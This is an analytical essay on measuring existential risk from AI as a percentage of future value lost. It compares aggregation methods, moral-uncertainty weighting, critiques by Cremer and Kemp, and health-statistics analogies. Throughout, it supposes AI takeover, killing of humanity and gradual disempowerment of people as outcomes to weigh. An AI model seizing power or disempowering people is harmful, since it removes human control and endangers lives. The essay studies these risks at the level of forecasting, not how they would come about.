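Suppose an AI takeover would reduce one of the five factors, such as freedom, to zero and leave the other four unchanged. A forecaster who multiplies the factors thinks the takeover would destroy all of the future's value, while one who averages them thinks it would destroy a fifth. If both put the chance of takeover at 50 per cent, the first forecaster's expected loss is 50 per cent and the second's is 10 per cent.

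The 3 per cent figure depends heavily on the factors being independent. A civilisation wise enough to get one right might well get the others right. If all five always had the same value, the average would be one-sixth of the maximum, or about 17 per cent. People may also aim for a great future. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

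The toy model also produces many futures of middling value. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that focusing exclusively on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were either very good or very poor, with little in between. We could then learn most of what we wanted to know from the probability of a poor future, and forecasters would have less need to estimate shares.

### When the benchmark is zero or negative

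The measure also assumes that the future is worth more than extinction. Greaves points out that several moral views cast doubt on this, or at least on the idea that extinction would be an enormous loss.

Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never come into existence lose nothing, and it is unclear how bad extinction is on these views. On a simple version, only the welfare of people alive now matters. A forecaster who held that version could still say that extinction destroys 100 per cent of future value, but she would mean the value of the remaining decades of about eight billion lives. A forecaster who held the total view would include the lives of everybody who might ever live in 20 billion galaxies.

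On other views, the future has negative value. If only suffering counts, the best future is one without any, and painless extinction would achieve that immediately. Some people who also count happiness still think humans harm other animals so much that our early extinction would be an improvement.

Suppose an event makes the future 10 points worse. To express this loss as a percentage of future value, we divide 10 by how many points better than extinction the future would have been without the event.

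| Value of the future compared with extinction | Loss from the event |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 10% |
| 20 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 1,000% |
| 0 points | No answer |
| −1 point | −1,000% |
| −100 points | −10% |

The event does the same harm in every row, but the loss in the last row is negative, so the event appears to be a small improvement.

The definition of existential catastrophe also gives absurd results when the future has negative value. If the future is worth −100 points and the threshold is 50 per cent, an event counts as a catastrophe when the loss is greater than −50 points. Breaking a teacup therefore counts, and so does improving the future by 40 points (a loss of −40), but extinction (a loss of −100) does not.

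This problem can also affect people who are only unsure whether the future will be good. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) for the Effective Altruism Forum's debate on extinction and better futures, one participant wrote that the value of the future if civilisation survives seemed positive, "but not robustly so". Suppose a forecaster gives the future a 55 per cent chance of being worth 100 points and a 45 per cent chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 10 points, so an event that lowers it by 5 points destroys half of it. If she lowers the 55 per cent to 51, the expected value falls to 2 points and the same event destroys 250 per cent of it.

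For somebody who thinks humans do too much harm to animals, Greaves suggests using the value of human lives alone as the benchmark. That gives a positive number to divide by, but the resulting percentage leaves out the harm to animals that made a new benchmark necessary. Such a forecaster could instead report losses as a share of the distance between the worst and best feasible futures, which is always positive. But a 10 per cent loss on that scale isn't the same as losing 10 per cent of the future's value above extinction.

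Some outcomes may be impossible to compare. A forecaster might think that a world of contented humans under AI rule is neither better nor worse than a free but troubled one. Yet she doesn't consider them equally good, because making the contented humans slightly happier would not make their world better than the free one. Given a choice between AI rule and a gamble between a free human future and extinction, she prefers the gamble if the chance of the free future is above 70 per cent and AI rule if it is below 20 per cent, but she cannot rank the two options when the chance is in between.

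A forecaster who thinks some outcomes can't be compared may be able to say only that AI rule would destroy between 30 and 80 per cent of future value. If she puts the probability of AI rule at 20 per cent, her expected loss is between 6 and 16 per cent. Learning more about AI might never narrow that range, even though it looks like ordinary uncertainty. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly set views like hers aside, although they don't consider them unreasonable. They also note that the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that, on some views with incomparable outcomes, we can still say how many times better one thing is than another.

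### Averaging over moral views

A forecaster who isn't sure which moral view is right might want to average them. Suppose she considers two views equally likely. On one, a world run by AI keeps 90 per cent of the value of a human future, and on the other it keeps nothing. The obvious average is 45 per cent. But this assumes that the two views have equal stakes, meaning that the gap in value between extinction and a human future is the same size on both. If the gap is ten times as large on the view that gives the AI world nothing, the average becomes

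(1 × 90% + 10 × 0%) / (1 + 10) = about 8%

If the gap is instead ten times as large on the view that favours the AI world, the average is about 82 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of takeover, her expected loss could therefore be about 4 or 18 per cent, even though she has not changed her mind about what will happen or about either view.

Neither view settles how large its gap is compared with the other's. Moral views of this kind rank outcomes and gambles, and we can multiply all of a view's scores by ten without changing its rankings. The size of the unit matters only when we add one view's scores to another's. To do that we need an exchange rate between their units, and philosophers have proposed several ways to find one.

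The simplest rule is to treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on every view. This gives us 45 per cent if the best feasible future is a human one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this rule is implausible because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this rule, anyone who learned this should have given views without a ceiling less than a billionth of their previous influence over decisions about things of a known size. It would be absurd for those views to matter less because more was at stake. Treating the gap between the worst and best feasible futures as equally large on every view has the same problem.

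Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have explored another method, which rescales each view's scores until they vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. No view then has higher stakes in general than any other. But the method requires a probability for each outcome. In our example, the average value of an AI-run world is about 46 per cent if a human future, an AI-run world and extinction are equally likely, and about 53 per cent if their probabilities are 20, 70 and 10 per cent. So two people with the same doubts about morality could value an AI-run world differently because they disagree about how likely it is.

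A third method relies on choices about which different views agree. One view sets no limit on value, a second limits only how good things can be, and a third limits both how good and how bad they can be. The first two agree about every choice between bad outcomes, so they could share a unit for suffering. The second and third agree about every choice between good outcomes, which gives them a shared unit for happiness. Linking all three views through these units gives the first view the highest stakes and the third the lowest.

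The methods can rank the same two options in opposite orders. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one, dividing their confidence equally among these three views. The cautious option gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and 5 per cent chances of the best feasible future and extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. When they fix the gap between extinction and the best future, the cautious option wins easily and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. When they equalise how much the scores vary, the cautious option wins narrowly. When they link the views in pairs, the ambitious option wins easily.

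They don't draw strong conclusions from this, though they think the more plausible methods give views that set no upper limit on value more influence over choices between good futures. They also mention a reason to think the opposite. If we didn't know what kind of world we lived in, people who held such views would most want influence in worlds where far more value was possible than in ours, so they might accept having little say here.

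### Whose values?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp note that methods for handling moral uncertainty tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh other views if we assume a large future population. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, also make a broader criticism of the field. They think it relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism with priority for the far future and the hope that humans will turn into something better.

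In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) write that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". They doubt most people share those values. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that very strange.

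Cremer and Kemp think that leaving "value" undefined, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, can make the problem worse, because researchers may fill the gap with their own values without noticing. Readers can at least see Bostrom's commitment to advanced technology and reject it. Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and only then reflect on what its potential is. They argue that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we have some idea of what it is.

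They propose studying the probability and causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. People who agree that extinction is bad can have very different reasons. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. A measure that uses *painless* extinction as its zero leaves out much of what she objects to.

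The criticism applies strongly to AI because the main published guesses about how much value AI successors would retain come from three people, Christiano, Greenblatt and Barnett. Using those guesses to rank policies lets these three decide how much human control is worth.

However, leaving values out makes it impossible to compare different outcomes. Suppose one policy lowers the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points and another lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 5. A government can't decide between these policies from the probabilities alone, and either choice implies a judgment about how bad the two outcomes are. Studying only extinction doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves the dictatorship out of the comparison.

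Greaves doubts that a value-free definition would help people who disagree morally. They could agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events are, or agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events count. Neither situation seems clearly better to her for useful discussion.

Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and mainly want researchers to state their assumptions and give more people a say. Public deliberation could produce estimates of retained value that represent far more people than current ones do. But if one citizens' assembly decided that comfortable disempowerment would destroy 20 per cent of the future's value and another decided on 90 per cent, a government that wanted a single figure would still have to decide how to weigh them.

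## When is one combined number more useful than separate probabilities?

A foundation that wants to improve the long-run future might fund alignment research, pandemic defences, or work on how well humans and AI systems will live if nothing goes badly wrong. Like the government choosing between less risk of extinction and less risk of dictatorship, it can't decide from separate probabilities alone. It also has to compare reducing a risk with making the future slightly better for everyone who survives, and it can do this by measuring both in terms of future value lost.

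MacAskill and Trammell built a model for this purpose in the supplement to *Better Futures*, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). It has only two variables:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for surviving, is the probability that no event by 2100 more or less guarantees a future of near-zero value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. The model ignores any value before 2100, because longtermists think nearly all the value comes later. It also leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries, which MacAskill and Trammell assume nobody can affect today.

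They suggest 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F. With these figures, as in the earlier comparison of benchmarks, removing the whole risk raises expected value from 8 per cent of the best feasible future to 10, a gain of 2 points. Making every future we survive into as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even a modest improvement in F, from 10 to 12.5 per cent, would do as much good as removing the whole risk.

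The ratio of the two gains, S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), is very sensitive to both S and F. The second row below is their main example, and the other rows show the range they consider reasonable.

| S | F | Gain from removing all catastrophe | Gain from perfecting the futures we survive into | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
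| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

(The supplement's table lists the gains from a 1 per cent improvement in each problem. In its last row, both gains are a hundred times too large, but their ratio is right.) MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end of this range and settle on a ratio of about 100.

A list of catastrophe probabilities could not have led to this comparison, because it would leave out futures that avoid catastrophe. But the ratio depends heavily on how good we think the best feasible future is. If F were 0.01 per cent and S stayed at 80 per cent, the ratio would be about 40,000. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a critique of the series, points out that if value is the product of hundreds of factors, work on flourishing could be astronomically more important than work on survival, even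 if we can make almost no progress on it. I would take this as a reason to distrust the ratio, though some will take it as a reason to work only on flourishing.

The ratio also compares the value of solving each problem completely, but nobody can fund a complete solution to either. To estimate what extra money would achieve, MacAskill and Trammell multiply the ratio by how neglected each problem is and how easy it is to make progress. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. These two guesses roughly cancel out, and they conclude that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable in priority. They say that if their case fails, tractability is probably the reason.

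The case for working on flourishing could easily fail at the first row's ratio of 1.9. Suppose flourishing is only 10 times more neglected than survival and 100 times less tractable. Work on flourishing is then still 3.6 times as valuable as work on survival if the ratio is 36, but work on survival is about five times as valuable if the ratio is 1.9.

There are good reasons to expect slow progress on flourishing. Rules on AI rights or the ownership of other star systems need governments to agree, and superintelligent AI may arrive before today's research has any effect. According to the critique, a space treaty signed now might also be worse than one written later with superintelligent AI's help. But MacAskill and Trammell were once very sceptical that anybody could do much about AI takeover, and they think events have proved them wrong.

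### When a takeover counts as survival

The model has to divide futures into those we survive and those we don't, and MacAskill and Trammell count any future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive. If only futures worth exactly zero counted, almost all current longtermist work would be classed as work on flourishing, because a world run by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. In a footnote, they admit that their threshold classes some AI takeovers and human coups as failures to survive and others as survival with a low F. They considered dividing futures by whether humans were in control, but found that line very blurry.

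The cut-off is so low that an AI takeover could count as survival even if it killed every human being. Greenblatt estimates that a future controlled by AI systems that seize power would be worth 10 to 30 per cent as much as a human one. If a human future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, the AI future would be worth 1 to 3 per cent of the best, which is at least ten times the cut-off.

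Suppose the 20 per cent risk consists of a 5 per cent chance of extinction with no successor and a 15 per cent chance of AI takeover. If a takeover leaves nothing, S is 80 per cent, F is 10 per cent and the ratio is 36. If a takeover leaves 2 points, it counts as survival. S then rises to 95 per cent, F falls to about 8.7 per cent and the ratio rises to about 198, although the future's expected value has risen only from 8 points to 8.3. Preventing takeovers would still gain 1.2 points, but this would now count as work on flourishing. Someone who saw only the 95 per cent figure for S might think we were fairly safe.

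### What a narrow escape tells us

The model can also lead us to greatly overstate the benefit of reducing risk, by valuing each percentage point removed at the average value of the future. MacAskill and Trammell show why with their example of the well-run world, worth 19 per cent of the best feasible future, and the badly run world, worth 1 per cent. News of a coming catastrophe makes us 95 per cent sure that we live in the badly run one.

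The same is true if we learn that somebody stopped the catastrophe just in time. The future that we have just saved is therefore worth, on average,

0.05 × 19% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.9%

Before we heard the news, we would have said 10 per cent. In this example, removing the whole 20 per cent risk gains 0.38 points rather than 2.

Even that may be too high, because a world that came so close to disaster this century will probably face similar dangers in the next. MacAskill and Trammell add that, on some moral views, such worlds could be so prone to threats and mass suffering that saving them would make things worse. The correlation could also be reversed, as in their argument about efficient algorithms, but they think that argument is weaker. If they are right, converting a probability of takeover into value lost will usually overstate the gain from prevention. One can correct for this by estimating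 how good the future would be in the worlds where a takeover nearly happened, and using that figure instead of the average.

### What one percentage leaves out

The expected share of future value lost doesn't show how many people alive today would die. A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value means an expected loss of 10 per cent and about 800 million expected deaths. If there were instead a 10 per cent chance that AI systems leave everyone on Earth in peace but take the rest of the universe and waste it, the expected loss would still be about 10 per cent, assuming value is proportional to resources, but there would be no expected deaths.

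People alive now would pay a lot to avoid extinction. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that, at this value, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. A politician can use a probability of extinction to argue for such spending without estimating the value of the distant future. A percentage of future value lost is much less useful for this purpose.

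A combined number also leaves out consent. MacAskill and Trammell note that hardly anyone is interested in making sure that a misaligned AI builds a somewhat better future even if it kills us all. If we counted only future value, such work could compete with saving everyone's lives. People might reasonably object if a funder chose that work over saving their lives without asking them.

A single percentage also doesn't show how the loss is distributed, which matters to anyone who cares about fairness. A loss of 10 per cent might mean that everyone's life is slightly worse than it could have been, or that most of a civilisation flourishes while a minority, perhaps of digital minds, lives in misery.

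Even a funder who cares only about total value needs the separate probabilities to act. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against pandemics without anyone's permission, and pay for alignment research to reduce the risk of takeover. Protecting the interests of digital minds would probably take legislation. Two forecasters who both report an expected loss of 10 per cent could want to spend money on entirely different things, because they may expect the loss to come from different risks.

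The word "catastrophe" can also mislead. Suppose humanity settles permanently for a wonderful civilisation across the whole Milky Way, and loses a good chance of doing the same in billions of other galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, this is an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, but the people living there would find that description very odd. A defender could fairly reply that the term marks how much is at stake, and that a vast amount was, but the word would still mislead everybody else.

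Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that we find it more natural to think about events than about things that fail to happen. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. We could likewise say that the Milky Way civilisation missed something even better. They also advise saying "extinction risk" when that is what we mean, since everyone understands the phrase and "existential risk" is jargon. A forecaster can therefore give her probability of extinction under that name and report lost value separately.

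### How health statisticians combine death and illness

Public health officials have faced a similar problem for decades, because some diseases mostly kill people and others mostly disable them. The World Bank commissioned the first Global Burden of Disease study for its 1993 *World Development Report*, and the study introduced a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. WHO (2013) sets out the current method in its guide to estimates for 2000 to 2011:

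DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

Statisticians calculate the first part by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard number of years that a person of that age could still have lived. They calculate the second by multiplying the number of people who have a condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A death in the early thirties counts as about 60 lost years. WHO's estimates for 2015 gave blindness a weight of 0.338 (Mathers, 2017, *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2015*). One death in the early thirties therefore counts as much as about 176 people being blind for a year.

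The disability weights play the same role as the share of value we assign to each AI outcome, and people have argued about them from the start. Blindness had a weight of 0.6 in the older studies, which relied on small groups of health professionals. For the 2010 study, researchers surveyed about 30,000 members of the public, asking which of two people was healthier, and the weight fell to 0.195. The researcher Erik Nord suggested that respondents may not have thought of blind people as unhealthy, because they aren't ill in the everyday sense. The 2010 weights also rated heroin dependence as worse than terminal cancer, and complete deafness as slightly less bad than mild neck pain. Critics could find these faults because the weights were public, and WHO raised the weights for blindness and deafness in its own estimates.

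The totals also depended on two other value judgments. The early studies discounted future years of health by 3 per cent a year and gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age. The 2010 study dropped both adjustments after consulting 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists, and WHO followed. For the same deaths in 2011, dropping them raises the years of life lost from 765 million to 1,567 million. WHO also adopted a longer standard lifespan, which raises the figure to 2,016 million.

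Those figures cover only deaths, but the adjustments also change full DALY totals. *Estimating the economic and social consequences for patients*, a study of sleeping sickness in Zambia, puts the total for one group of patients at 221.5 DALYs with both adjustments and 285.2 with neither. Including their long-term disabilities raises the unadjusted total to 426.2.

The ranking of diseases depends much less on discounting and age weights than the totals do. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (2006), edited by Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and colleagues, tests several combinations of the two on the figures for 2001. Without discounting, malaria and measles become more important because they mainly affect children. But no combination changes the order very much, because some diseases are far more common or deadly than others.

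We can't expect the same stability for AI, where two forecasters can swap ranks when we change the value assigned to a takeover. Health statisticians can also count deaths that have already happened. And the discount rate matters far more over the very long run. At 3 per cent a year, an endless future is worth only about 33 times as much as the present year, so a future in other galaxies would hardly count. One argument for discounting future health was that otherwise society should spend its whole health budget on research and disease eradication, whose benefits never end. The argument for giving existential risk priority over present problems has much the same structure.

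Health agencies also publish the parts behind the total, which can stay nearly the same while the parts change greatly. According to IHME, a research institute at the University of Washington, the world lost 2.503 billion DALYs in 1990 and 2.490 billion in 2010. Over that period, the loss from diarrhoeal diseases halved and the loss from HIV/AIDS more than quadrupled. In *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), WHO provides separate files for early death, disability and the total, and warns readers not to compare the new figures with its earlier ones.

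### A sample report

An estimate of AI risk could follow the same practice. The forecaster would publish the probability of each outcome, the share of value she thinks it would destroy, and the benchmark, and only then a total, given as a range. The following example uses made-up figures. The forecaster begins with her terms:

- **Period:** outcomes that begin before 2100.
- **Benchmark:** the expected value of the future if none of the listed outcomes happens, which she puts at 10 per cent of the best feasible future. Extinction with no successor counts as zero.
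- **What has value:** the welfare of everyone who ever lives, including conscious AI systems, with no discount for time.

She then lists mutually exclusive outcomes. The last two columns give her low, central and high estimates.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of people killed | Share of value lost | Expected loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills everyone | 3% | 100% | 70 / 90 / 100% | 2.1 / 2.7 / 3.0 |
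| AI takeover with survivors | 8% | 25% | 50 / 80 / 100% | 4.0 / 6.4 / 8.0 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 10% | 0% | 10 / 40 / 90% | 1.0 / 4.0 / 9.0 |
| Permanent human dictatorship | 4% | 1% | 25 / 50 / 100% | 1.0 / 2.0 / 4.0 |
| Total | 25% | | | 8.1 / 15.1 / 24.0 |

She can summarise this as a 25 per cent chance of a very bad outcome, about 400 million expected deaths, and an expected loss of about 15 per cent of future value, with a range of 8 to 24 per cent. That range reflects only her uncertainty about value. If every probability might also be half or twice what she wrote, the range widens to between 4 and 48 per cent. The 15 per cent is the expected fraction of value lost, which can differ from the fraction of expected value lost. If she thinks these outcomes mostly threaten worlds whose futures would have been half as good as average, she should halve the 15 per cent to get the fraction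 of expected value lost.

A reader who disagrees about one row can change it and add up the column again. The table can also help with a decision that reduces one danger and increases another. In the Forethought series, MacAskill suspects that putting a single project in charge of building superintelligence looks worse if we care about the quality of the future. Such a project might be more careful, but it would concentrate power. Suppose it would halve the chance of both kinds of takeover and double the chance of a permanent dictatorship. On the forecaster's central figures, the expected loss falls from 15.1 to about 12.6 per cent, so the project is worth having. On her low figures for takeover and her high figure for dictatorship, the loss rises by about 1 percentage point, so the project is a mistake. Expected deaths fall by about 200 million in both cases, and an opponent of the project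 would have to explain why the extra point of future value matters more than preventing those deaths.
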